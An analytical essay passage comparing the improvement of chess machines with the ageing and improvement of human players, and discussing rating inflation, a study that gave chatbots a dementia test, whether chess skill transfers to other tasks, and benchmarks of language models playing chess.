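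The studies also differ in whom they covered and what they measured. Strittmatter and colleagues covered 125 years of champions and their opponents, most of whom learned chess without a computer. If players now peak younger, an average over the whole period should put the peak later than it is for recent players. A player's highest rating also depends partly on one good run of tournaments, which can come at any point during a long plateau.

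World Chess suggests another reason for the gap: younger opponents have improved, so a player can find better moves at 35 than at 25 and still have a lower rating. That could happen if ratings failed to keep up with rising skill, but this is hard to reconcile with the view, reported by Howard, that a 2700 rating still means the same strength as in 1971.

### Have the best players improved?

The best players seem to have improved over the long run. Ribeiro, Mendes and colleagues (2013), in *Move-by-Move Dynamics of the Advantage in Chess Matches Reveals Population-Level Learning*, analysed more than 70,000 high-level games from over 150 years. White has a small advantage from moving first, and over time its average size grew to 0.17 of a pawn. Ribeiro and colleagues interpret this as the chess population as a whole learning the game, though it could also mean that White's opening play improved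 faster than Black's.

In the most detailed study of recent decades, Bilalić and colleagues used Stockfish 16 to grade over 11.6 million moves played between 1985 and 2021. For each year they took the top 20 players in the world, the top 20 under the age of 20 and the top 20 over 65. Half the moves were by these players and half by their opponents. The researchers left out fast games, the first ten moves and everything after move 60.

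Their main measure is an accuracy score that gives less weight to errors that hardly change who is likely to win. Engines count advantages in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Losing 200 centipawns in a level position is a blunder, but a player who is already winning easily can lose that much and still win easily.

The curves in Bilalić and colleagues' study rise unevenly, although their summary describes mostly steady improvement at all ages. The top 20 players stayed about level until the mid-1990s, improved until the early 2010s, then levelled off and played worse in 2020 and 2021. The pandemic or shorter time limits may explain the dip. Juniors improved sharply around 1999, give or take a year. Seniors showed no lasting improvement until the mid-2010s, and the early data on them are sparse because many of the best rarely played.

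The people in each age group also changed. A 65-year-old in 1985 was born around 1920, and a 65-year-old in 2021 around 1956. Better play by the later group may reflect a stronger generation reaching 65, so it doesn't show that anyone improved in old age.

The improvement was also small. From 1995 to 2010 the top 20 chose the engine's best move only around 2 percent more often. Strittmatter and colleagues had found a rise of over 8 percent in about the same period. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the earlier study followed only world champions and their opponents. Both studies were large, yet their estimates differ fourfold, so any exact figure for human progress is uncertain.

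The timing of the juniors' jump helps explain an apparent conflict noted earlier. Medical Xpress describes a sharp rise in performance in the 1990s, which sounds like a period effect, while Strittmatter and colleagues favour cohort effects. Both could be right if the new tools mainly helped people who were still learning. Players who were young in the 1990s would then have improved much more than those who were already established.

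### Engines as teachers

Personal computers, chess databases and the internet all spread in the 1990s, so the timing alone can't show that engines caused the improvement. Bilalić and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between the accuracy of the top 20 and the rating of the best available engine, but any two measures that rise over the same 37 years will be correlated.

Comparisons between people with and without engines are better evidence. Bilalić and colleagues describe Gaessler and Piezunka's study of chess in the 1980s, when West German players could buy chess computers and Soviet players mostly couldn't. The West Germans improved more. Chess in the two countries differed in many other ways, but only players weaker than the computers they could get showed the gains, as you'd expect if they were learning from the computers.

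It would also explain why the top players started later. Until the late 1990s, no engine they could run at home was good enough to teach them much.

The change in Go was more sudden. According to Bilalić and colleagues, the quality of professional moves was fairly stable until a free engine based on deep learning appeared in early 2017. It rose by over half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years, with the largest gains among younger players. Shin and colleagues found that Go players doing military service in the Korean army, who had no access to the new engine, didn't improve significantly, while players with access did. The soldiers presumably also had less time for Go, so the comparison is imperfect, but together with the timing it is good evidence that the engines helped.

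Go players learned new ideas as well as how to avoid mistakes. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that Shin and colleagues found a remarkable increase in opening innovation between 2018 and 2021.

Elite chess showed no such jump when similar engines arrived. The older chess engines were already around 200 points above the best humans, and the new ones added less than 30. The best Go program before the breakthrough had been far below the best professionals. Go players could suddenly learn from a much stronger program, while chess players had already been learning from superhuman ones. Magnus Carlsen called AlphaZero his hero and changed his style, but his play in 2018 and 2019, as measured by the engine, was slightly less accurate than in 2012 and 2013.

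Grandmasters may still be able to learn particular ideas from AlphaZero. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, grandmasters solved puzzles before and after studying concepts extracted from the program. They solved 0.85 more puzzles on average afterwards (standard error 0.12), doing better on 8 of the 13 concepts and worse on 2. The paper describes this as a proof of concept because it had so few participants, and notes that they may only have learned to look for stranger moves.

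*AI, ageing and brain-work productivity* found that the distribution of ratings in professional shogi, or Japanese chess, had a main peak at 1600 and a small bump above 1800 from 2013 to 2019. Earlier periods had only one peak. A few players may have benefited much more from engines than the rest, but a handful of exceptional talents would produce the same pattern.

### Rating inflation and the record of 2882

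In the early 1970s, only Fischer and Anatoly Karpov had ratings above 2700. Howard counts 35 players above 2700 on the July 2026 list. Kasparov became the first to pass 2800 in January 1990, and 15 players had passed it by July 2026. The average rating of the top ten started rising in the late 1980s and levelled off in the last few decades.

The rise in top ratings could reflect better play or rating inflation, in which the same rating comes to represent weaker play. The average rating of the whole list can't show which, because it fell steeply when FIDE lowered the entry requirement and let in weaker players. Among players rated at least 2205, the original threshold for men, the average has stayed roughly constant since the early 1980s. This is only weak evidence against inflation, because excluding players below a fixed rating limits how far the average can move.

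Howard mentions the growth of the rating list as one possible reason for the higher top ratings. The first list had 555 players and the latest has about 560,000. The best players in a larger group should be stronger. But much of this growth came from lowering the entry requirement, which added club players to the list but no new grandmasters.

Grading moves is a more direct test. If players rated 2700 in 1971 and in 2026 make equally good moves, the number has kept its meaning. Howard reports that researchers using this method found no real inflation, so the top players have simply become stronger. I would be more cautious about

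 that conclusion, because memorised engine preparation raises the accuracy of modern games, and a study that doesn't allow for it will underestimate inflation. The improvement among juniors and the evidence from Go still make it likely that much of the rise is real.

The highest human rating has risen slowly. Fischer reached 2785 in July 1972, Kasparov 2851 in 1999 and Carlsen 2882 in May 2014. That is a rise of 97 points in about 42 years, or a little over 2 points a year. Howard reported in August 2026 that Carlsen's record still stood, and he thinks the best humans may be near their limit.

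A record held by one person is weak evidence of a human limit. Ratings are also relative, so a player can reach 2900 only by staying far ahead of the other grandmasters. Against opponents averaging 2750, they would have to score about 70 percent. Carlsen scored only 67 percent when he went 125 games without a loss between July 2018 and October 2020, winning 42 and drawing 83. If his rivals improve as fast as the leader, the record can stand for decades while everyone plays better. The accuracy data don't suggest that this has been happening, however, since the top 20 stopped improving by that measure in the early 2010s, around when Carlsen set the record.

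## Setting the machine curve against the human curve

If a machine improvement curve and an ageing curve use the same rating scale, they can share a chart, and the distance between them is the gap between the machine and the person. Let M(t) be the strength of the best machine at date t, and H(a, t) the strength of a human player who is a years old at that date:

gap = M(t) − H(a, t)

The gap is negative while the person is stronger. Its change between two dates has three parts:

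change in gap = machine gain − ageing change − generational change

The ageing change is how much one player's strength changes from the starting age to the final age, so it is negative for a player in decline. The generational change is how much better a later-born replacement plays than the first player did at the same age. It is zero when the same person plays both times. In that case, any benefit from better books or training in the meantime counts as part of the ageing change, because one person's record can't separate that benefit from the effect of age.

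### An illustration

As an illustration, suppose a player is 35 in 1980 and 63 in 2008, and loses 120 points in between, close to the average loss Elo found. Suppose also that machines start 480 points behind this player and gain 30 points a year.

- Machine gain: 28 years × 30 points = 840 points
- Ageing change: −120 points
- Change in gap: 840 + 120 = 960 points

The machine goes from 480 rating points behind the player to 480 ahead, and its expected score rises from 6 points in 100 games to 94. The player's decline with age accounts for 120 points of this 960-point change, or an eighth. If the player's rating had not fallen, the machine would have finished 360 points ahead, with an expected score of 89 in 100 games.

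Ageing also affects the crossing date, when the machine draws level with the player. Without any decline that would be 1996, and a steady decline brings it forward to 1994. The real effect is probably smaller, because several studies found a plateau lasting into players' forties, so most of the decline would come after the machine had caught up.

Now suppose the opponent in 2008 is a different player, who is 35 and plays 60 points better than the first player did at 35. The ageing change is zero and the generational change is 60, so the gap moves by 840 − 60 = 780 points.

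Ageing's share of the change depends heavily on how fast machines improve. At Kurzweil's rate of 45 points a year, ageing would account for about 9 percent. It would account for half only if machines gained a little over 4 points a year, far less than anyone has estimated for chess.

### Counting the same decline twice

An opponent's current rating already reflects the effects of ageing. If a machine draws a long match with a 35-year-old rated 2600, its performance rating is 2600. If it draws with the same player at 63, now rated 2480, its performance rating is 2480. Lowering the machine's rating further because its opponent was past his best would subtract the same 120 points twice.

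The 30 points a year that Sonas found machines gaining on people could be misread in a similar way, because it already leaves out whatever people gained through better play. If every human player had improved by 2 points a year while human ratings stayed flat, the machines' own gain would have been 32 points a year.

But Wiesend points out that FIDE ratings react slowly to a decline, so playing less helps an ageing player preserve a rating. In his sample of players followed from age 60 to 70, the most active hundred played about 48 games a year on average, and the least active hundred played about 9.

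The update rule gives a rough idea of the size of the lag. Against an equal opponent, a player who is overrated by 1 point scores about 0.0014 of a game point less per game than expected, which lowers the rating by about 0.014 points if K is 10. If a player gets 4 points weaker every year, their rating eventually falls as fast as their strength but stays too high, by about 6 points at 48 games a year and about 30 at 9 games a year. A machine that beat a veteran who rarely played would therefore get slightly too much credit.

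### Kasparov at 26 and at 34

Kasparov was 26 when he beat Deep Thought in October 1989 and 34 when he lost to Deep Blue in May 1997. Elo estimated that players peak at about 36, which would mean Kasparov was still improving when he lost. In the study of world champions' moves, performance rises slowly until about 35, while the study of living grandmasters would put him three or four years past the average peak. His rating peaked in 1999, two years after the defeat.

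Kasparov would have been in decline at both matches if the estimated average peak age of 21.6 applied to him, but ageing would still explain little of the change in the gap between him and the machines. Deep Thought's rating was 244 points below Kasparov's in 1989, and Deep Blue's score in 1997 implies a lead of 58, so the gap moved by about 300 points in seven and a half years. If Kasparov had been losing 4 points a year, that would account for 30 of them. The 300 is very uncertain, since an estimate from a six-game match could easily be off by 150 points or more, but Kasparov's record shows no sign of the decline needed for ageing to explain the change.

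Vladimir Kramnik was also in his prime when he drew with Deep Fritz in 2002, at 27, and lost to it in 2006, at 31.

Age would matter more in a rematch today, but Kasparov would have no realistic chance even with the strength he had at 36, if the Swedish list is anywhere near the human scale. Leela Chess Zero's last rating on that list was 735 points above his peak. Kasparov turned 63 in April 2026, and if he followed Elo's average he would now be about 120 points below his best.

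### Why the best human line need not fall

An ageing curve follows one person, while the best human is usually not the same person for long. Champions decline, but someone younger can take over before the decline shows.

If every champion played at 2800 from age 25 to 40 and then lost 4 points a year, a new champion turning 25 every ten years would keep the best human rating at 2800, even though each individual declined. If champions were instead born 25 years apart, the older one would be 50 and rated 2760 by the time the next turned 25, so the best human rating would fall by 40 points before returning to 2800.

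The best human rating can also rise simply because more people play, even if no generation is better on average. Suppose playing strength follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200 points. The best of 1,000 players will be about 650 points above the average, and the best of 10,000 about 770. Ten times as many players would therefore raise the top rating by about 120 points, as much as Elo's average player loses between the peak and age 63. Real ratings may not follow a bell curve so far from the average, so the exact figure isn't reliable.

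The best machine at each date is also a maximum, taken over programs. It is therefore reasonable to compare the best machine with the best human, or one program with one person. It is misleading to compare each year's best machine with one ageing player and treat the result as a measure of machines against humanity.

| Line on the chart | What the points have in common | Can it fall? |
|---|---|---|
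| One player's strength | The same person at different ages | Yes, with age or lack of practice |
| Best human at each date | The title of best; the person changes | Yes, if nobody replaces a declining leader |
| One unchanged engine's strength | The same program on the same computer | No |
| The same engine's rating | The same program, but its opponents change | Yes, if its opponents improve |
| Best machine at each date | The title of best; the program changes | Only if the strongest machine stops playing |

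An unchanged engine will play as well in twenty years as it does today, given the same computer and thinking time, but its rating can still fall. If four of five equal engines, all rated 3000, are replaced with versions 100 points stronger, and the people running the list keep the average at 3000, the new versions will settle at 3020 and the old engine at 2920. On a chart, the old engine's 80-point drop would look just like ageing. If they had fixed the old engine's rating at 3000 instead, the new versions would have risen to 3100.

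A human rating can fall for the same reason. When a 55-year-old grandmaster loses 80 points, some of the loss may come from younger opponents having improved. Anyone can check this for an engine by running the old version again, but nobody can test a grandmaster against their younger self.

### Flat, rising and falling human lines

Kurzweil assumed that the best human play would stay flat. Sonas, writing on ChessBase in 2003, expected it to keep rising. A forecaster might also draw a falling human line by tracking one champion into old age.

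To see how much the choice matters, start with the lead of roughly 300 points that, in Sonas's estimate, top grandmasters had over machines around 1993. Suppose that machines gain 45 points a year on a scale that doesn't drift. Then:

years until level = 300 / (45 − yearly human gain)

| Assumed human line | Human gain per year | Years until level |
|---|---|---|
| Falls like one player past the peak | −4 | 6.1 |
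| Flat | 0 | 6.7 |
| Rises like the highest human rating | 2 | 7.0 |
| Rises a little over half as fast as machines | 25 | 15 |
| Rises as fast as machines | 45 | never |

The falling line, the flat line and the slow rise all give dates within a year of each other. The human line affects the date substantially only if people improve at roughly the machines' rate, as they would have had to for Sonas's deadlock to last another ten years.

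People who gained 45 points a year for ten years would be 450 points stronger, enough to score 93 out of 100 against their earlier selves. The studies that graded players' moves found no improvement close to that size. Sonas had another possibility in mind, that grandmasters would get better specifically at playing against computers and perhaps even pull ahead again. Such gains might not show up in their games against each other, and would also have depended on the programs keeping their weaknesses.

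A flat line was therefore a reasonable assumption for predicting when a machine would beat the champion. The falling line applies instead to predicting when a machine will beat a particular person.

### Four ways to measure time

The two curves also plot strength against different things. Everyone ages a year per calendar year, but the amount people practice varies. Between the ages of 60 and 70, Wiesend's most active players played more than five times as many games as the least active.

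Vaci and Bilalić, with Bartosz Gula, fitted a model in which each year without a tournament lowered a German player's rating by about 9 points, separately from any effect of age. Wiesend rejects that model for other reasons, but it makes sense to treat inactivity and ageing as separate effects. He also describes Jefim Rotstein, whose rating rose from 2215 at age 58 to 2418 at 72 and was still 2330 at 86. An average ageing curve would have predicted a decline over those years.

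The best chess machine of 2020 was stronger than the best of 2010 because programmers had worked on new versions and bought faster computers, so the slope of the machine curve depends on how much effort and money went into chess. If developers had stopped in 2010, the curve would have gone flat, while human players would still have aged.

Training time is a machine's closest equivalent to a person's years of learning. AlphaZero's strength would form a steep curve if plotted over its training, but a chart by calendar date shows the finished program as a single point. The 49 years that machines took to go from beginner to champion are the history of a research field, so it is misleading to compare them with the fifteen years of learning that a gifted child needs. Comparing the number of games played would be fairer, and by that measure AlphaZero learned far more slowly, because it needed many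 millions.

### Chatbots and a dementia test

An unusually clear example of people mistaking a machine curve for an ageing curve comes from a medical journal. In *Age against the machine*, Dayan, Uliel and Koplewitz (2024) gave five versions of popular chatbots the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short screening test for dementia. Its tasks include copying a cube, drawing a clock showing ten past eleven, counting down from 100 in sevens, and recalling five words after a delay. A score of 26 or more out of 30 counts as normal. The chatbots got the questions in writing rather than aloud.

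| Chatbot | Total (of 30) | Cube (of 1) | Clock (of 3) | Delayed recall (of 5) | Time and place (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4o | 26 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 25 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 22 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.0 | 16 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Dayan and colleagues concluded that most of the chatbots showed signs of mild cognitive impairment and that "older" chatbots, like older patients, tended to do worse. Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 were less than a year apart, and they suggested that the six-point difference between their scores might indicate rapidly progressing dementia.

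They used "older" to mean released earlier. They tested each version only once, so they could not measure whether any chatbot got worse. In a study of people, the difference they found would be called a difference between birth cohorts. The same scores, arranged by release date, form a machine improvement curve, on which Gemini gained six points in less than a year.

Even the pattern by release date is weak. It holds within each of the two pairs from the same company, but ChatGPT 4 came out nine months before Gemini 1.0 and scored nine points more. ChatGPT 4o scored higher than ChatGPT 4 only because it copied the cube, which it managed only after the testers told it to draw with typed characters. Four of the five chatbots also lost two points because they didn't say where they were. With those two points, ChatGPT 4 and Claude would have passed. Claude answered that the place would depend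 on where the user was. Dayan and colleagues compared this to the way patients with dementia deflect the question, but it's a sensible answer from a program with no information about its location.

Dayan and colleagues wrote that they used terms from human ageing only as metaphors and didn't mean that programs can have neurodegenerative disease. Their paper appeared in the Christmas issue of the *BMJ*, which traditionally carries light-hearted research. In its press release, BMJ Group (2024) mentioned the essential differences between brains and language models but ended by suggesting that neurologists might soon be treating "virtual patients".

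Some journalists took the metaphor literally. HealthDay's *Chatbot "Brains" May Slow with Age* (2024) reported that AI programs appear to develop cognitive impairment as they age. A reader commenting under Language Log's *Age against the machine* pointed out that impairment is a condition while decline is a process, and that the earlier chatbots had been worse from the start. The reader blamed the paper as well as the press for using words like "neurodegenerative" so freely. That seems fair, since the abstract describes age as "a key determinant of cognitive decline".

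Live Science's *Older AI models show signs of cognitive decline, study shows* describes the letters that followed in January 2025. Aya Awwad, a research fellow at Mass General Hospital, objected that the test was designed for people and that drawing and self-orientation have little to do with what chatbots might do in a clinic, such as summarizing medical literature. Dayan replied that many critics had taken the framing too literally, and that he and his colleagues had questioned the chatbots as they would patients to show how differently chatbots and people process information.

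Awwad questions the test's construct validity for chatbots. Healthy adults can draw a clock, so a patient who can't may have lost the ability, but a chatbot that never could draw one hasn't. Likewise, the cut-off of 26 works for patients because doctors know how healthy people score. The chatbots did make the visual mistakes, though, and such mistakes would matter in any job that involves reading scans or charts.

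Aaron Sterling, who runs a medical data company, and Roxana Daneshjou of Stanford wrote that the study should have tested the models more than once, including after significant updates. Repeated tests are the right way to look for decline, but an update creates another version. To look for ageing, researchers would have to test an unchanged model years apart, and they should expect the same score except for random variation in its answers. A company could make a chatbot worse by training it further on poor material, as another Language Log reader suggested, but that would be an effect of training and could happen in a week.

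Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the dementia test on newer chatbots, but a different fixed test also shows older versions scoring lower. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* tested eight models and a group of neurology residents on 107 written questions. The residents scored 64.9 percent. ChatGPT-3.5 scored 53.3 percent, ChatGPT-4 68.2, ChatGPT-4o 81.3 and ChatGPT-5 84.1. Gemini rose from 39.3 percent in its first version to 77.6 in version 2.5. ChatGPT-3.5's lower score doesn't suggest that it had forgotten any neurology.

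Progress on visual tasks was less clear. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) used 51 visual tests, 29 of them from clinical batteries, and found profound deficits in the models compared with people. More recently, *Humans Outperform Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) in Non-Verbal Tests* reported that people were still better at mentally rotating objects and reasoning about figures. Such findings apply to particular model versions and can go out of date within months.

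*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests for language models, treats the failures on the dementia test as one symptom of a fundamental limitation in deep understanding. This is a better reading than decline, because it attributes the failures to abilities the models never had. It is much less certain that the limitation is fundamental, since Gemini 1.0 couldn't copy the cube but Gemini 1.5 could less than a year later.

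## Whether skill at chess carries over to other tasks

Doctors can use a clock drawing to screen for dementia because they know how the task relates to other abilities in people. Using a chess rating as a guide to general capability requires a similar link between chess and other tasks. Psychologists have measured that link in people and have also looked for transfer, which is improvement on one task that comes from skill or training in another. Researchers can now study both in language models, the programs behind chatbots, which can attempt chess although nobody built them for it.

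### Chess skill and intelligence in people

Stronger chess players do slightly better on tests of mental ability. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) pooled 19 studies with 1,779 participants and found an average correlation of 0.24, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation was similar for each kind of ability, at 0.24 for solving unfamiliar problems, 0.22 for knowledge gained from experience, 0.25 for short-term memory and 0.24 for processing speed.

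A correlation of 0.24 means that differences in ability are associated with only about 6 percent of the variation in chess skill (0.24 squared is about 0.06). If we know only that someone is one standard deviation above the average player at chess, our best guess is that they are 0.24 standard deviations above average in ability, or 3 to 4 IQ points.

The correlation between chess skill and the ability to solve unfamiliar problems was 0.32 in samples of children and teenagers but 0.11 in adults. It was also 0.32 among unranked players and 0.14 among ranked players. Young players are more likely to be beginners, so the differences by age and by skill may partly be the same effect. Chess skill also correlated more with numerical ability (0.35) than with visual and spatial ability (0.13), which is surprising because people play chess by looking at a board.

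Too little variation in IQ can't explain the weak link between IQ and chess skill among ranked players, at least in the five studies that reported full IQ scores. A narrow range can weaken a correlation, which is why height hardly predicts success within a professional basketball league, where everyone is tall. But the IQ scores in those five studies had an average standard deviation of 14.8, close to the usual 15 in the general population.

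The psychologist Anders Ericsson instead proposed that experts acquire specialised mental mechanisms that gradually bypass general ability. The lower figure for ranked players fits this explanation, but it isn't zero, whereas Ericsson and two co-authors had claimed in 2007 that IQ and expert performance in chess don't correlate at all. Some earlier studies found correlations near zero, but one of them had only 25 participants, and in a sample that small, chance alone can easily move a correlation by 0.4 in either direction.

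### Do chess lessons make children better at other things?

A correlation between chess skill and cognitive ability isn't enough to show that chess improves the mind. Sala and Gobet point out in *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* (2017) that people with better cognitive ability may be more likely to take up chess and do well at it. To find out whether chess improves cognitive ability, researchers have to give lessons to some children and not to others.

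Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, combined the results of trials that compared children who had chess lessons with children who hadn't. Those who had lessons scored 0.34 standard deviations higher, averaged over all the cognitive and school tests. The difference was 0.38 in mathematics and 0.25 in literacy. The overall effect would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd.

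In most of the trials, the children who did not get chess lessons carried on as usual, which makes them a passive control group. Children who get chess lessons also get a new activity, extra attention and perhaps a belief that the lessons will make them cleverer, and any of these could raise their scores. An active control group gets a different new activity, so both groups have these advantages but only one learns chess. Only one of the chess trials had an active control group, and the effect in that trial was 0.10.

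One trial is not much to go on, but Sala and Gobet found the same pattern in two other kinds of training that had many more comparisons:

| Training | Effect against passive controls | Effect against active controls |
|---|---|---|
| Music lessons | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working-memory exercises | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Working-memory exercises, tested only on other memory tasks | 0.46 | 0.44 |

The last row shows that some effects remain even when training is compared with active control groups. Practising one memory task helps with other memory tasks, which psychologists call near transfer. Far transfer, between tasks with little in common, such as chess and mathematics, mostly disappears in those comparisons.

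Research on chess masters gives good reason to expect that skill at chess carries over little to other tasks. Much of their skill consists of recognising tens of thousands of familiar arrangements of pieces, which does not help with fractions, for example. Sala and Gobet conclude that cleverer people tend to play chess and play it better, and that there is little evidence that chess makes anyone cleverer. For chess lessons, the second conclusion rests mostly on analogy with music and memory training, so it could still be wrong.

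### Why a strong correlation in people wouldn't help with machines

Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine, can't read the questions on an IQ test, but the human correlation between chess skill and cognitive ability would still predict a high score for it. In the studies that Burgoyne and colleagues pooled, players with Elo ratings averaged 2018, with a standard deviation of 177, and players who took full IQ tests averaged 120.5. Leela's last Swedish rating, 3586, is almost nine standard deviations above that average rating. Multiplying by the correlation, 0.24, puts its predicted ability 2.1 standard deviations above the players' average, or an IQ of about 152.

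A stronger correlation would make the prediction worse. At 0.9, the same calculation gives Leela an IQ of nearly 240.

The calculation fails because, as McCarthy's example of repeating digits showed, abilities that go together in people needn't go together in a machine. Chess engines differ in how fast they search and how well they judge positions, but these differences don't affect their scores on arithmetic word problems, which are all zero. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) describes engines as tailored to chess and unable to generalize, even though some of the techniques behind them have worked elsewhere.

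### Transfer of a method and transfer of a skill

AlphaZero is the best-known case of a technique that worked beyond chess. DeepMind used the same training procedure for chess, shogi and Go. The program repeatedly played against itself and adjusted its neural network to predict good moves and likely winners. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The chess network takes in an 8-by-8 board and chooses among chess moves, so it can't accept a position from Go, which uses a 19-by-19 board.

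The method therefore carried over to new games, but the skill did not. A person who has played chess for years usually picks up shogi faster than someone who has never played a board game, because ideas like checkmate and sacrifice apply in both. AlphaZero's shogi network had no such help because it started from scratch. To test whether skill transfers, researchers would have to start the shogi training from the finished chess network (altered to fit the larger board) and see whether it needed fewer games than a new network.

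The transfer of a method matters, because a company with a procedure that works on many games can build a strong machine for each of them. Together the machines would be good at many tasks, although no single one would be. But people still have to choose each new task and set up the training. AlphaZero's procedure also needs exact rules, a clear winner and the chance to play millions of games quickly. Its success at chess is good evidence about other problems with those features, but much weaker evidence about, say, running a shop.

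### Language models that play chess

Unlike a chess engine, a language model uses the same trained network to answer questions about law, write computer code and choose chess moves. If it played chess well, that would be at least some reason to expect its other work to be good too.

The first result to attract attention came in 2023, when Nicholas Carlini found that OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct could play chess if he gave it the moves so far in the standard notation for recording games. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that later analysis attributed this to memorised patterns. The result also depended on the format. When Kolasani and colleagues asked four chat versions of GPT-3.5 to look up the board and submit a move, none completed a game.

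*LLM CHESS* first tested models against a very weak opponent, a program that picks legal moves at random. Each model played 30 games as Black. On its turn, it could retrieve the board, retrieve a list of legal moves, or make a move. It lost if it gave three unusable answers in a row or used up ten exchanges without moving.

Like the four versions of GPT-3.5, 31 other models lost every game by breaking the instructions. Among the remaining 44, reasoning models, which their developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, checkmated the random player in 45 percent of games on average, compared with 0.7 percent for the rest. GPT-4o won one game, lost two and drew 27. Most of its games ran to nearly the limit of 100 moves because it couldn't checkmate an opponent that made no effort to defend itself. Only OpenAI's o3, at its medium reasoning setting, won all 30 games.

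Failure to follow the instructions ended 72 percent of the games played by non-reasoning models and 24 percent of those played by reasoning models. Across the models, about 38 percent of individual mistakes were illegal moves, often made when the model had the list of legal moves. The rest were answers that the testing program couldn't interpret as one of the three actions.

### How strong was the best model?

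Kolasani and colleagues then matched the better models against Dragon, a chess engine with adjustable strength. They estimated a rating of 758 for o3 at its low reasoning setting, the strongest model they tested this way. The average user of the website Chess.com is rated 611, so o3 should score about 70 percent against that user. Under the Elo formula, though, a player with one fixed strength should have produced quite different results:

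| Dragon's approximate rating | o3's score | Score that a rating of 758 predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 82% | 94% |
| 375 | 73% | 88% |
| 500 | 76% | 78% |
| 625 | 68% | 64% |
| 750 | 72% | 46% |
| 1375 | 3% | 2% |

(The predictions include the 35 points that Kolasani and colleagues allow for always playing Black.)

The model did worse than predicted against the weakest opponents and much better against one rated 750. Each row covers only 32 or 33 games, but luck probably doesn't explain the gaps at both ends. One possible cause is that the researchers counted a game as lost when a model took more than ten minutes to reply, which can happen even against a weak opponent. Dragon's lower levels may also be closer in strength than their labels indicate. Either way, the 758 figure combines how well o3 plays with how often it fails to play at all.

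The harness, the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions, also made a large difference. Against the random player, o4-mini at its low setting scored 73 percent in the standard version of the test. With the same chess knowledge, it scored 97 percent when the researchers put the board and the legal moves directly in the instructions, so that it only had to name a move.

Another experiment in *LLM CHESS* passed the suggestions of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that often broke the instructions, through a second model that followed them reliably. The score against the random player rose from 32 to 63 percent, and every game ended properly. DeepSeek-R1 had lost many games for reasons that had little to do with chess. *LLM CHESS* sets out to measure the ability to answer in the required form, which is useful, but someone who saw only the rating would probably take the rating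 as a measure of chess strength.

### Legal moves and good moves

*ChessArena* separates knowing the rules from playing well. Liu and colleagues had 13 language models play more than 800 games against each other, a random player and Maia-1100, an engine designed to play like a human amateur. They also tested single moves in 1,000 positions and set 1,008 puzzles, in which the player had to find every move of the solution. These are the results for some of the players. The language models' ratings and moves come from tests in which they had no list of legal moves:

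| Player | Rating | Legal moves | Moves among the engine's top three | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random player | 1524 | 100% (from a list) | 15% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1623 | 72% | 29% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1616 | 86% | 41% | 14% |
| o3 | 1948 | 98% | 62% | 56% |
| Maia-1100 | 2220 | 100% | 78% | 75% |

No language model beat Maia-1100. The best, o3, was far ahead of the other models, but about 2 percent of the moves it proposed were illegal. If such errors are independent, the chance of getting through 40 moves without one is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45 percent. Beginners also make illegal moves, but players rated near the level of a good amateur don't make them in half their games.

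The reasoning models had more trouble keeping track of a game than knowing how the pieces move. Asked to name the piece on a given square and list its legal moves, DeepSeek-R1 identified every piece, and 99 percent of the moves it listed were legal. But when Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 the list of moves played so far instead of the current position, so that it had to work out the position itself, its share of legal moves fell from 83 to 45 percent. The share for o3 fell from 98 to 87 percent.

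The ratings in the two studies can't be compared. The rating pools have different starting points, so the random player, which plays the same way in both, is rated 1524 in *ChessArena* and −122 in *LLM CHESS*. The order of the players can also differ between them. An early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 42 percent against the random player in *LLM CHESS*. In *ChessArena*, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a list of legal moves was rated 295 points above the random player, a gap that predicts a score of about 85 percent against it.

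The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the ratings don't show how well the models of late 2026 play. Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, also has a chess contest in its Game Arena, where eight language models played blitz-style games, according to Liu and colleagues. Contests like these will be easier to measure progress with if they keep the same harness and opponents from year to year.

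### Do models that play better chess reason better?

Kolasani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between language models' chess ratings and their scores on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming. This is much higher than the correlation of 0.24 between chess skill and mental ability in people.

The evidence for a link between chess and programming is thin. The p-value was 0.089, so if the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this large would turn up by chance about 9 percent of the time. The correlation and p-value together imply a sample of only seven. The 95 percent interval for the true correlation therefore runs from about −0.14 to 0.95, which is compatible with anything from no relationship to an almost perfect one.

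The seven points aren't independent, either. Only eight entries played Dragon, and six of those were the low, medium and high reasoning settings of two models, o3-mini and o4-mini, so at least five of the seven points come from those two models. Turning up the setting gives a model more time to think, which tends to improve both its chess and its programming, and this could produce much of the correlation. That would still be a real common cause of skill at both tasks, which chess engines don't have. But the correlation is better evidence about what happens when one model thinks for longer than about whether, of two different models, the better chess player will also be the better programmer.

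Even if the scores rise together, their levels are far apart. Kolasani and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 did better than 89 percent of competitors on the programming site Codeforces and solved 74 percent of the problems in a hard American mathematics contest for school students. But the best model they tested against Dragon was only slightly better than the average Chess.com user. The contrast is even larger than it looks, because people who enter programming contests are a more select group than people who play chess online.

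Inferring general capability from a chess rating therefore greatly overestimates an engine and may greatly underestimate a language model. In 2025 Stockfish had a higher chess rating than o3, though only o3 could write an email.

### Training language models on chess

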